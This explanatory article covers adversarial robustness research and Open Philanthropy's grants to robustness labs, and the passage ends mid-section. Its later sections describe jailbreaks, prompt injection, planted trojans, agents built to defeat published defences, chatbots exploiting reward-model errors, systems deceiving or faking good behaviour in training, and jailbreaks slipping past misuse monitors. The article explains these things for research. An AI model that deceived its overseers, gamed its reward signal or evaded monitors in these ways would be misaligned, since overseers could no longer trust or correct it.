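# Philanthropic funding of adversarial robustness labs and its relevance to alignment

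## What is adversarial robustness?

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model performs on the worst inputs an attacker can choose within stated limits. Ordinary accuracy, by contrast, is an average over inputs that nobody chose with ill intent. The research field developed mostly around image classifiers, which label pictures as, for example, "cat" or "dog". From 2018, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, funded several academic groups in the field because it hoped their work would make advanced AI safer. Whether that hope was sensible depends partly on technical details, especially how much an image altered to fool a classifier has in common with a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules.

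### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Spammers had been getting messages past filters for years, but the term dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They took photographs that a well-known network, AlexNet, labelled correctly, and used optimisation to find very small changes to the pixels that would produce a different label of their choosing. When they chose "ostrich" for one batch, AlexNet gave that label to every altered picture, although the pictures look the same as the originals to a person.

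Random noise reduces a model's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to a standard collection of handwritten digits that the digits became hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced it to zero. Digits altered to fool one model often fooled others too, with error rates ranging from 2% to 87%.

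*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like straight-line functions. Earlier guesses had blamed the networks' extreme complexity. A small calculation shows why straight-line behavior would be enough to cause the vulnerability.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, can be represented as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a very basic classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or -0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Suppose also that an attacker can change each number by at most 8/255, which is eight steps on the brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

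The attacker raises every number that has a positive weight and lowers every number that has a negative one. Each change is tiny, but they all push the score the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Now let coin flips decide which numbers go up and which go down. Most of the pushes cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

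√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

To turn a "cat" into a "dog", the attacker lowers the picture's score. The chosen change takes a score of 0.5 down to about −0.46, while the random change hardly moves it. The first shift is about 55 (√3,072) times as large as the second, and this ratio grows with the size of the picture. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in research, it is about 388.

Real networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, so Goodfellow and colleagues tried the same trick on them. In a network, the role of the weights is played by the gradient of the error with respect to the input, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel would increase the error. Their "fast gradient sign method" changes every pixel in that direction by the full permitted amount, in one step. On handwritten digits, with a fairly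 large permitted change, one network then misclassified 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

It is less clear how much of the phenomenon the linear account explains. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position* that the field has struggled to fully understand why these vulnerabilities exist.

### Training against an attacker

The obvious remedy is to train the model on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size barely helped, as expected from the calculation above. But a network trained this way may resist only one-step attacks.

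The version that lasted comes from Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT, which later received one of Open Philanthropy's grants. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues began by writing down what a robust model would have to achieve. Ordinary training looks for model parameters, θ, that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. They put an attacker inside that average:

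min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is a change to the image, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over images. The inner maximisation finds the permitted change to each image that does the most harm to the current model. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters so that even this worst case does little harm. If the final value were close to zero, no permitted attack would work.

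Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the permitted range around the image, computes the gradient, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss. It pulls any pixel that exceeds the limit back to the limit (the "projection"), then repeats the process with a new gradient. For small colour images, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 each, within a total limit of 8/255. Adversarial training alternates this attack with the outer step, which is ordinary training on the attacked images with their correct labels, so each new attack starts afresh against the slightly changed model.

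To check whether an attack of seven small steps finds something close to the worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. Their experiments support this conjecture but don't prove it, and it doesn't cover attacks that use something other than gradients.

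Adversarial training costs something in accuracy and a good deal in computing time. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, measured both on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes:

| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 minutes |
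| Adversarial, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 minutes |
| "Free" adversarial | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 minutes |

Most of the time in adversarial training is spent computing the attack. Each step of the attack needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, so a K-step attack multiplies the computation by roughly K + 1. Earlier teams had needed 53 and 128 graphics processors to train on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues avoids most of the extra computation by using one backward pass to update both the model and the attack, which made it possible to train on ImageNet in two days with four processors.

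Some of the extra computation turned out to be avoidable, but the loss of eight or nine points of accuracy on ordinary pictures remained, and even the robust models got more than half of the attacked pictures wrong. Network size also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the strong attack, some learned nothing and gave the same answer to every picture.

### Threat models and guarantees

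A figure like 45.8% can't be interpreted without a statement of the limits on the attacker, which researchers call a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences by Carlini, Athalye, Mądry and others, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to produce any wrong label or a particular one. For images, the attacker's capabilities are usually limited by a cap on how much any pixel can change, such as the 8/255 above. A "white-box" attacker can inspect the whole model, while a "black-box" attacker can at most send it inputs and see its outputs. The guide recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule borrowed from cryptography.

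The cap on pixel changes is unrealistic, as the guide acknowledges, because a real attacker could rotate the picture or put a sticker on the road sign. The argument for the cap is that it defines the problem precisely enough to measure progress, and that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer restrictions. Withstanding tiny changes does not guarantee that a model will withstand those attackers.

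Studying attacks can also be useful when a real attacker is unlikely, because a deliberate search might find rare failures that random testing would probably miss. Suppose a system fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so their results would almost always look the same as those for a system that never fails.

Adversarial training offers no proof that a stronger attack will not succeed, and many other defences of the period fell to stronger attacks. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within the threat model changes the model's answer. Randomised smoothing was the first method of certification to scale to large networks, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives exactly how much it guarantees. The method adds fresh random noise to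 each of many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes the most common label. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a label that wins by a wide margin still wins. If the noise has size σ and the winning label takes at least a share p of the copies (more than half), the answer cannot change for any alteration of total length below σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. On ImageNet, the method certified 49% of test pictures as correct and safe against alterations up to a length of 0.5. This is a small alteration, equal to about a third of one brightness step per colour value when spread evenly over a 224-by-224 picture. Certifying each picture took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, and because the vote is a sample, the certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

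### Alignment and jailbreaks

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably try to do what their designers intend, though definitions vary and some conflict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that a common definition refers to an AI's goals and values, but that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. It says that in practice much research uses the definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

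How closely robustness relates to alignment depends on how alignment is defined. If alignment is about behaviour, any input that produces forbidden behaviour exposes an alignment failure, so robustness is almost by definition part of alignment. If alignment is about what a system is trying to do, a system could have the right aims and still be tricked, or resist every trick outsiders attempt while having the wrong aims.

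A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines it similarly, as an attack by the user that gets round restrictions on a model's output. Early jailbreaks needed no mathematics. For example, people told ChatGPT they were researchers studying the harms of language models and asked for help writing examples of what such a model should never say.

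A jailbreak resembles an adversarial example in that training has produced good behaviour on ordinary inputs, and someone searches for an input on which that behaviour breaks down. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, treat a jailbreak as a malicious user's adversarial example. Their best evidence comes from models that accept images along with text. They could get such models to produce abusive text by altering an image's pixels, so the attack from image classification still works when part of the input is an image.

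With text alone the likeness is weaker, and the difference lies in the set S of permitted changes in Mądry's formula. For images, a limit on changes makes sense because the right answer depends on the original. If someone replaces the cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct label and there has been no attack. A request for bomb-making instructions has no original to stay close to. The developer wants no input to produce those instructions, so the attacker may write anything at any length. Rando and colleagues list role-play, social engineering, very long prompts and strings of gibberish among the methods that have worked. Without a limit, there is no agreed setting, like 8/255, at which to compare two defences.

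The inner maximisation is also harder for text. PGD works on images because a pixel can become very slightly brighter. Text is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with nothing in between, so the gradient may point towards an input that matches no actual text. Rando and colleagues judged in 2025 that skilled people still found stronger attacks on text than automated searches did, whereas automated attacks had easily done better on images. This is a problem for adversarial training, which needs a strong automated attack inside the training loop.

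The loss L is also harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier, because a computer can check whether a picture's label is right, but "harmful" has no exact definition. Researchers at first searched the model's answers for set phrases, and later used a second language model as the judge, which attackers may also be able to fool. Many of these automated judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. People without the relevant expertise are not very reliable judges either, since they cannot easily tell whether bomb instructions would work. A model that refuses every request would look perfectly robust, so testers also have to measure the model's usefulness, which has no exact definition either.

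## Which robustness labs received philanthropic money, when and how much?

Most of the known philanthropic money for adversarial robustness labs dates from 2021, when Open Philanthropy recommended twelve grants to academic researchers, worth $5,374,413 in all. The research boom came earlier, in the late 2010s. Mądry's group published its version of adversarial training in 2017, and Zico Kolter and two colleagues published randomised smoothing, their method of certification, in 2019. Mądry and Kolter got their grants in 2021, too late to have paid for either result. Open Philanthropy's grants purely for robustness and machine-learning security during the boom came to only about $109,000.

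One or more Open Philanthropy staff, called "grant investigators", look into each grant. Open Philanthropy then recommends the grant to Good Ventures, the foundation it advises, and Good Ventures pays. Both organisations publish short pages about their grants, so the same grant can appear twice, sometimes with different details.

The 2021 grants came at different times. Open Philanthropy's *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research* describes a grant to Cihang Xie. Good Ventures' page on a later grant to Xie, *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*, dates the first to January. Robin Jia's grant came in August, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*. Open Philanthropy also lists August for Aditi Raghunathan's first grant, and Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records, lists it for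 Shibani Santurkar's (*Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)*). A few more grants followed over the next two years, including one to Chaowei Xiao in August 2022 (Good Ventures, *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*).

The table lists the grants in order of date, with the largest first within 2021. A dash marks a grant with no stated term.

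| Award date | Lead researcher or project | Amount | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Workshop on machine learning and computer security, Stanford | $6,771 | One event | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2018 | Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr, Stanford | $100,000 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Late 2010s | Daniel Kang, Jacob Steinhardt, Yi Sun and Alex Zhai | $2,351 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley (several topics) | $1,111,000 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
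| 2021 | Aleksander Mądry, MIT | $1,430,000 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | Ludwig Schmidt, Washington | $730,000 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | Wieland Brendel, Tübingen | $590,000 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford | $330,792 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2021 | Shibani Santurkar, Stanford | $330,792 | 3 years | Longterm Wiki |
| 2021 | Dawn Song, UC Berkeley | $330,000 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
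| 2021 | David Wagner, UC Berkeley | $330,000 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2021 | Robin Jia, Southern California | $320,000 | 3 years | Good Ventures |
| 2021 | Matthias Hein, Tübingen | $300,000 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | Cihang Xie, UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
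| August 2021 | Aditi Raghunathan, UC Berkeley | $87,829 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2022 | Aditi Raghunathan, Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | 3 years | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2022 | Chaowei Xiao, Arizona State | $200,000 | 3 years | Good Ventures |
| January 2023 | Cihang Xie, UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | – | Good Ventures |
| Early 2023 | Matthias Bethge, Tübingen | $575,000 | – | Open Philanthropy |
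| After 2021 | Stephen Casper, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $45,000 | – | Open Philanthropy |

These grants total about $7.87 million, 68% of it from 2021. That share depends mostly on how much of Steinhardt's $1,111,000 grant, the second-largest in the table, counts as robustness money. Open Philanthropy gave it to let Steinhardt pay students to work on robustness, value learning (getting an AI system to work out what people want), ways of combining different people's preferences, and other areas of machine learning. The grant's description doesn't divide the money between these topics. If none of it counts, the 2021 share rises to 79%. Even if all of it counts, the 2021 grants total more than four times all earlier grants combined.

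### Small grants during the boom

Daniel Dewey was the investigator for all four earlier grants. The three smallest look more like favours to promising people than a funding programme.

The $100,000 gift to Stanford supported research on machine-learning security led by Boneh, a professor of computer science, and Tramèr, then his PhD student. Machine-learning security overlaps heavily with robustness because both examine how models perform in the worst case. Open Philanthropy said it made the gift partly because it thought highly of Tramèr, and called the money "a small nudge" to the field.

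Good Ventures lists a grant of $2,539 for the workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Open Philanthropy lists $6,771 for the workshop and notes that the amount changed in June 2020. These are almost certainly the same grant, which Open Philanthropy later increased while the old figure stayed on Good Ventures' site, so adding the two amounts would count it twice.

Kang, Steinhardt, Sun and Zhai received $2,351 for technology costs. They were studying "unforeseen adversaries", attackers who use methods that a model's designers did not plan for.

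Open Philanthropy paid the four researchers as contractors, and said it doesn't usually publish pages for contractor agreements. So the public record may well be missing other such payments. They are unlikely to affect the totals much, because it would take more than 2,000 contracts of this size to equal the 2021 grants.

### Who got the 2021 money

Mądry's grant was more than a quarter of the 2021 total and nearly twice the size of the next largest, Schmidt's. Seven of the twelve grants were between $300,000 and $331,000 over three years, or roughly $100,000 to $110,000 a year. These similar amounts suggest that Open Philanthropy used a standard grant size rather than starting from each lab's budget, though this is a guess.

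Good Ventures describes Xie's second grant as $114,000 for the salaries and other costs of two graduate students. If that covered about a year, a typical 2021 grant could support around two students for three years, and Mądry's grant, at about $477,000 a year, could support around eight.

Five of the grants went to the established professors Mądry, Song, Wagner, Kolter and Hein. They received $2,720,000, or 51% of the total, and more than half of that went to Mądry. Open Philanthropy described the grants to Schmidt, Brendel, Tsipras, Jia and Xie as support for early-career research, and Santurkar received exactly the same amount as Tsipras. These six received $2,566,584, or 48%. Raghunathan's smaller grant was for postdoctoral work.

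Senior researchers did not generally receive more money, although the most prominent grant went to Mądry, a senior professor with a famous result. The other established professors averaged $322,500 each, while the six early-career researchers averaged about $428,000. The early-career average was higher because of two large grants, to Schmidt and Brendel.

The recipients were spread across eight universities, but some had worked together before. Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras co-wrote the 2017 paper on adversarial training, the field's best-known defence, with two other researchers. By 2021 the three were at different universities, and their grants together made up 46% of that year's total.

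A few Open Philanthropy staff handled most of the grants. Catherine Olsson was an investigator on at least nine of the twelve. She worked with Dewey on the grants to Mądry, Song, Wagner and Hein, with Nick Beckstead on those to Brendel and Xie, and alone on those to Tsipras, Santurkar and Kolter. Funding for a whole field can move quickly when it relies on so few people's judgement, but it also depends heavily on their views of the field.

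Olsson and Dewey also investigated a $150,000 grant to the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning for research on machine-learning security led by Gary McGraw. The table omits this grant because the institute was not an academic robustness lab. According to Open Philanthropy, the plan was to classify the known attacks on machine learning, explore a hypothesis about how a system's representation of its data affects its risks, and analyse the risks in the design of whole systems. Olsson and Dewey also worked on Mądry's grant, so this one probably dates from around the same time. Including it would raise the 2021 total to about $5.52 million.

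### MIT in proportion

Mądry's grant was the largest of the robustness grants, but robustness was a small part of what Open Philanthropy gave MIT to reduce risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also lists four grants to the university for research on AI trends and impacts, dated 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2025, which total about $20.3 million. The 2022 grant alone, at $13,277,348, was almost two and a half times as large as all twelve robustness grants of 2021 combined. MIT's total for reducing AI risks is about fifteen times what it received for robustness.

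This kind of work at MIT also had funding from outside Open Philanthropy. An entry on an online research portal, CPS-VO's *SaTC*, lists an MIT project on adversarially robust machine learning that ran from August 2018 to July 2021, starting well before Mądry's grant.

Once the later grants came in, Tübingen, in Germany, had received $1,465,000 in grants to Brendel, Hein and Bethge, slightly more than MIT's $1,430,000. Berkeley received $747,829 in grants to Song, Wagner and Raghunathan. Including Steinhardt's broader grant, Berkeley's total is $1,858,829, the highest of any university.

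### Later grants and the move to language models

The four university grants of 2022 and early 2023 total $1,232,235, less than a quarter of the 2021 sum. Two went to researchers who already had a grant. Raghunathan had moved from a postdoctoral position at Berkeley to a professorship at Carnegie Mellon, and her new grant funded research on adversarial examples there. Xie's second grant supported students in the same lab at Santa Cruz. The other two grants went to new recipients, Xiao and Bethge.

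Some later grants were explicitly for work on language models, and they were much smaller. Open Philanthropy gave Casper's project $45,000 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit, for work on latent adversarial training for large language models. This method perturbs a model's internal activations during training instead of its input. Gradient attacks are easier to run on activations than on words because activations, like pixels, can change by any small amount.

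Tramèr, the PhD student whose work Open Philanthropy had admired in 2018, had by now become a professor at ETH Zürich and was involved in three more grants:

- Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 so that Tramèr and Javier Rando, a PhD student, could run a competition at a 2024 conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Competitors had to detect "trojans", which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and can later set off with a chosen trigger.
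- A further $20,000 went to a project that Tramèr led with Xin Chen. Its aim, according to Good Ventures, was to use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to generate prompt injection attacks. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page, in the hope that the agent will obey them.
- The largest, at $130,000, dates from September 2024. Good Ventures' *ETH Zürich — LLM Adversarial Attacks Benchmark* describes a test of whether AI agents can themselves design and carry out attacks that defeat defences from the academic literature. Tramèr won this grant through an open call for tests of AI agents on important real-world tasks.

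In 2021 the subject was attacks on models. The last of these is a test in which the model is the attacker, doing a job that robustness researchers had been doing by hand.

Casper's grant and Tramèr's three later ones come to $220,000, about 4% of the 2021 total. Open Philanthropy may still have been interested in attacks on language models and paid for such work under other names. In December 2022, for example, it gave Purdue University $170,000 for language-model research, a title broad enough to include robustness. But funding under the old label did shrink. With the Berryville grant and Tramèr's three later grants added to the table's total, 2021 accounts for about two-thirds of the money, or more if the Berryville grant dates from that year.

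### What the amounts and dates measure

A grant's description does not always restrict how a lab can spend the money. Open Philanthropy described Bethge's $575,000 as support for research on adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety. The University of Tübingen's entry, *General support for Professor Bethge's research in the field of Computational Neuroscience*, records an early 2023 award from Good Ventures as general support for his research and lab. The recipient and the foundation match, so this is very probably the same money, but a lab that studies both brains and machines could spend general support on much besides robustness.

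The gift to Boneh and Tramèr was similar, and Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Machine Learning Security Research* describes it as unrestricted. The totals are therefore a good measure of what Open Philanthropy hoped to encourage, but a weaker measure of how much time researchers spent on robustness.

Award dates can also be a poor guide to when the work happened. When Xiao moved from Arizona State to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the rest of the three-year, $200,000 grant moved too. In March 2024, 19 months into the grant, Good Ventures put the remaining sum at $180,707, over 90% of the total. Open Philanthropy also updated the amount of Raghunathan's first grant in July 2023, almost two years after the award, which may explain the unusual figure.

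Most labs presumably spent their money faster than Xiao's did, but a three-year grant from August 2021 would still run until August 2024 if spent on schedule. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Open Philanthropy chose most of these recipients when the field was still mainly about image classifiers, but they could spend much of the money after chatbots had become available to study.

Open Philanthropy said very little in public about why it chose these labs. It published two sentences about Mądry's $1,430,000 grant. One gave the amount, recipient and purpose, and the other placed the grant within its work on risks from advanced AI. It gave three reasons for the 2018 Stanford gift, which was about a fourteenth of the size. For most of the 2021 grants, its only public explanation is that robustness research is "a means to improve AI safety". The investigators did not write these descriptions,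 but they reviewed many of them before publication, as did staff at several of the universities.

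## Why did funders think robustness mattered for alignment, and who disagreed?

Open Philanthropy's staff explained their interest in robustness more fully in talks, topic lists and calls for applications than on the grant pages. From 2017 to 2025 they believed fairly consistently that an AI system should behave well even on the worst inputs, but they changed their minds a good deal about which research would help. Several critics, some of them robustness researchers, shared the aim but doubted that the field was getting much closer to it.

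### Early reasons

Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, illustrated misalignment with a picture of a panda altered to fool a classifier. Dewey was then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risks, and later investigated the 2018 Stanford gift. Its trainers wanted the classifier to label pictures as a person would, yet it was easy to find a picture on which it did something completely different. Dewey thought this was a good simple example, but "not a full picture" of the problem.

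The two priorities for technical research in the talk were reward learning and reliability. Reward learning means getting a system to learn its goals from people when nobody can write those goals down exactly. Reliability matters because developers train a system on a small share of the situations it will face, and they need to know that it won't behave very differently in the rest.

Dewey's strategy was to build an academic field. Machine-learning departments already had people with the right skills, so grants to professors and students could draw them towards alignment. Consistent with this, Open Philanthropy later described its early work as building institutions and supporting talent, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. On this reasoning, a robustness grant might help alignment even if the defence it funded failed, because the researchers might go on to more useful work. But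 Dewey also called adversarial examples a "really hot topic" in machine learning, while describing AI risk in general as neglected.

Open Philanthropy gave similar reasons for its 2018 Stanford gift. It wrote that studying worst-case performance was a promising way to make sure models are "doing the right thing" in general, and it expected excellent work of this kind to be very important for AI safety. The "small nudge" was a bet that more money for neighbouring fields would move them in a direction Open Philanthropy liked.

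Reliability was also one of the main headings in the topic list for Open Philanthropy's PhD fellowship, alongside reward learning and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Open Philanthropy defined reliability as getting systems to perform as desired on inputs that are unlike the training data or designed to manipulate the system. It worried most about failures that lead a system to learn the wrong objective. This version of the list mentions Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, so it dates from the year of the largest robustness grants or later. Robin Jia's 2021 grant covered both kinds of input, since Good Ventures says it was for research on robustness and on generalisation to unfamiliar data.

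### Missing from the 2022 request

Robustness was not among the research directions in Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which closed on 17 January 2022. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years to work on measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, or truthful and honest AI.

Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote the part of the request that explained the risks. They described several ways in which training by human feedback could go wrong:

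- People may be unable to judge behaviour whose consequences are very complex.
- A system may learn to deceive the people who judge it.
- It may behave well in training but competently pursue the wrong objective in new situations.
- It may have the wrong objective already and behave well in training on purpose, so that its developers release it.

All of these failures can happen without an outside attacker. In April 2022 the request led to about $16.6 million in funding, roughly three times the robustness total for 2021. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) names 24 recipients, none of which had received any of the 2021 robustness grants.

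Open Philanthropy probably hadn't changed its mind about robustness, though the omission from the request suggests otherwise. Beckstead had investigated two of the 2021 robustness grants, and Open Philanthropy made several more after the request closed. It may have been funding robustness separately and using the request to find people working on other things, but this is a guess, since the request gives no reason for the omission.

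Robustness grants became rarer after that, but a shortage of staff may explain part of the fall. Peter Favaloro, who makes grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, later wrote that the organisation's small number of grantmakers had held back such funding over "the past year or two".

### The 2025 request

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which had a budget of roughly $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research, listed adversarial machine learning first among its five clusters of research areas. Of the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy marked eight as favourites, four of them in the adversarial cluster. It warned that the selection leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew well, so the order shouldn't be read as a strict ranking.

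In this cluster of research, one team tries to make an AI system follow a set of safety rules very reliably, and another team looks for unusual cases in which the system breaks them. Open Philanthropy considered this kind of testing necessary to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure low.

However, a typical adversarial example from image research, such as a network labelling a picture of a building "ostrich", would probably not have qualified, because it is a mistake. In a companion guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy asked for "competent" violations, in which a language model takes effective steps towards a goal that its developers tried to forbid. It was not interested in cases where the model merely misunderstands something or makes a mistake, because it expected mistakes to become rarer as models improve.

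Open Philanthropy also cared more about failures that nobody provokes than about attacks. It described this as a preference for safety over security. For example, it suggested searching records of real use for inputs that caused bad behaviour even though nobody had written them to trick the model.

Open Philanthropy wrote that adversarial training, the field's best-known defence, "generalizes poorly" in language models and makes them less capable in general. It asked for alternatives, including latent adversarial training, the method in Stephen Casper's earlier grant. In this method, developers perturb a model's internal activations, so they don't have to find the words that would cause the bad behaviour. Open Philanthropy liked this because a thorough search through all possible inputs may eventually become infeasible.

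But latent adversarial training has its own threat-model problem. Current methods search for harmful activations within a fixed distance of activations from known inputs, much as image attacks stay within 8/255 of the original picture. The inputs that cause rare and extreme behaviour may produce activations much further away, but if researchers widen the search too far, they find activations that no real input could produce. Open Philanthropy suggested fitting the search region to how real activations vary, so that the search goes further in some directions than in others.

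### Why the worst case matters

The simplest argument that robustness matters for alignment is that a powerful AI system might do irreversible damage in a single failure, and good average performance doesn't rule out such a failure. If so, developers need methods for finding or preventing a system's worst behaviour, which is what robustness researchers study.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Random tests would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a billion requests, but a system that receives a billion requests a day will fail that way about once a day.

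How much this matters depends on the first premise, because many failures do little harm. The AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI gave a toy example in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Suppose a self-driving car is trained with a reward of 1 point for reaching its destination and −10 for crashing, but a flaw also gives it 3 points for circling the block whenever it sees a certain pattern of stickers on the road signs. An attacker could use stickers to waste the passengers' time, but the car would still have a strong incentive not to crash.

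So developers might accept many adversarial examples if they could rule out the catastrophic ones. That would be an easier goal than the goal in image research, where every wrong label counts the same. But someone would have to define "catastrophic" precisely enough to train and test against it. And even if the argument is right that worst-case behaviour is important, experiments on pixels may not improve the worst-case behaviour of a language model.

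### Optimising against an overseer

A more technical argument starts from how developers train chatbots. People rate a sample of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then adjust the chatbot to give answers with high predicted ratings.

Suppose an answer a has true quality Q(a), and the reward model's prediction is off by e(a). The chatbot's training then pushes up the sum of the two:

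R(a) = Q(a) + e(a)

Some answers score well because they are good, and others because the reward model badly overrates them. Random answers might rarely hit one of these large errors, but an optimiser searching for high scores will tend to find them. This is close to the inner maximisation in Mądry's formula, with the chatbot's own training process as the attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) drew the same connection when it called adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

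FAR.AI extended the argument to most plans for aligning advanced AI. These plans use "helper" systems to train or check the main system, and the main system's training may exploit any weakness in a helper. FAR.AI rated the risk as high when the helper supplies the training signal, as a reward model does, and low to medium when the main system only learns to imitate people, because imitation gives it little incentive to deceive. It also rated the risk as low to medium for tools that only test a finished system, but higher if developers keep adjusting and retraining the system until it passes.

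Some evidence for this comes from ordinary chatbots. FAR.AI noted that reward models still give high scores to some gibberish, which is why developers penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

A common reply is that people can keep rating new answers during training, correcting the reward model's errors as they appear. A fragile reward model would then mainly cost money, because people would have to rate more answers. FAR.AI accepted that this helps, but thought the main system might exploit errors faster than people could correct them, or learn to fool the people as well. Greater robustness would help with the first problem but much less with the second, because a reward model that predicts people's ratings perfectly will also reproduce their mistakes.

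### Misuse

O'Gara (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*, pointed to a different danger, that someone will use a capable model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but jailbreaks get around this training, and a decade of slow progress on robustness suggests that the weakness won't disappear by itself. O'Gara concluded that robustness deserved more funding and researchers, but no more than 5% or 10% of the research by people focused on AI safety.

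O'Gara acknowledged that this argument depends on two conditions. Developers must keep the weights of the most dangerous models private, because anyone who can download a model can retrain it to stop refusing. Potential attackers must also be able to send these models requests.

Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, replied in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that a company could probably prevent the worst misuse with models no more robust than those of the time. A serious attacker would need many harmful answers, and the company would only have to catch one request to ban the person and call the police. Suppose the attacker needs 100 answers and automated monitors flag each request with a probability of just 5%. The chance that the monitors miss all 100 is

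0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

so the company would catch such an attacker 99.4% of the time.

The calculation treats the 100 requests as independent. A jailbreak that gets past the monitors once may well get past them every time, in which case 100 requests are hardly more likely to be caught than one. Redwood Research's answer was to run several different monitors at once and ban people quickly, so that nobody could practise against the monitors.

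O'Gara pointed out that automated monitors are also models that attackers can fool. Human monitors would be expensive. If a subscriber sends 300 messages a month and someone spends 15 seconds reading each, the wages come to $6.25 a month at $5 an hour, or $18.75 at $15 an hour, out of a $20 subscription. O'Gara agreed that existing systems could probably reach the 5% that Redwood Research needed, but expected defence to become harder as models began to accept images. By the end of the exchange, both sides thought that more robustness would help, but they disagreed about how much robustness a company needs before its other safeguards are good enough.

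### Unrealistic attackers

The best-known criticism of the field came from researchers within it, Gilmer and colleagues, who included Ian Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper had introduced the one-step attack. They looked for a real product or service where attackers would have to keep their changes to an input invisible, and found no compelling case. Spammers write their messages from scratch. People who stream pirated boxing matches can crop the picture visibly, because their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down.

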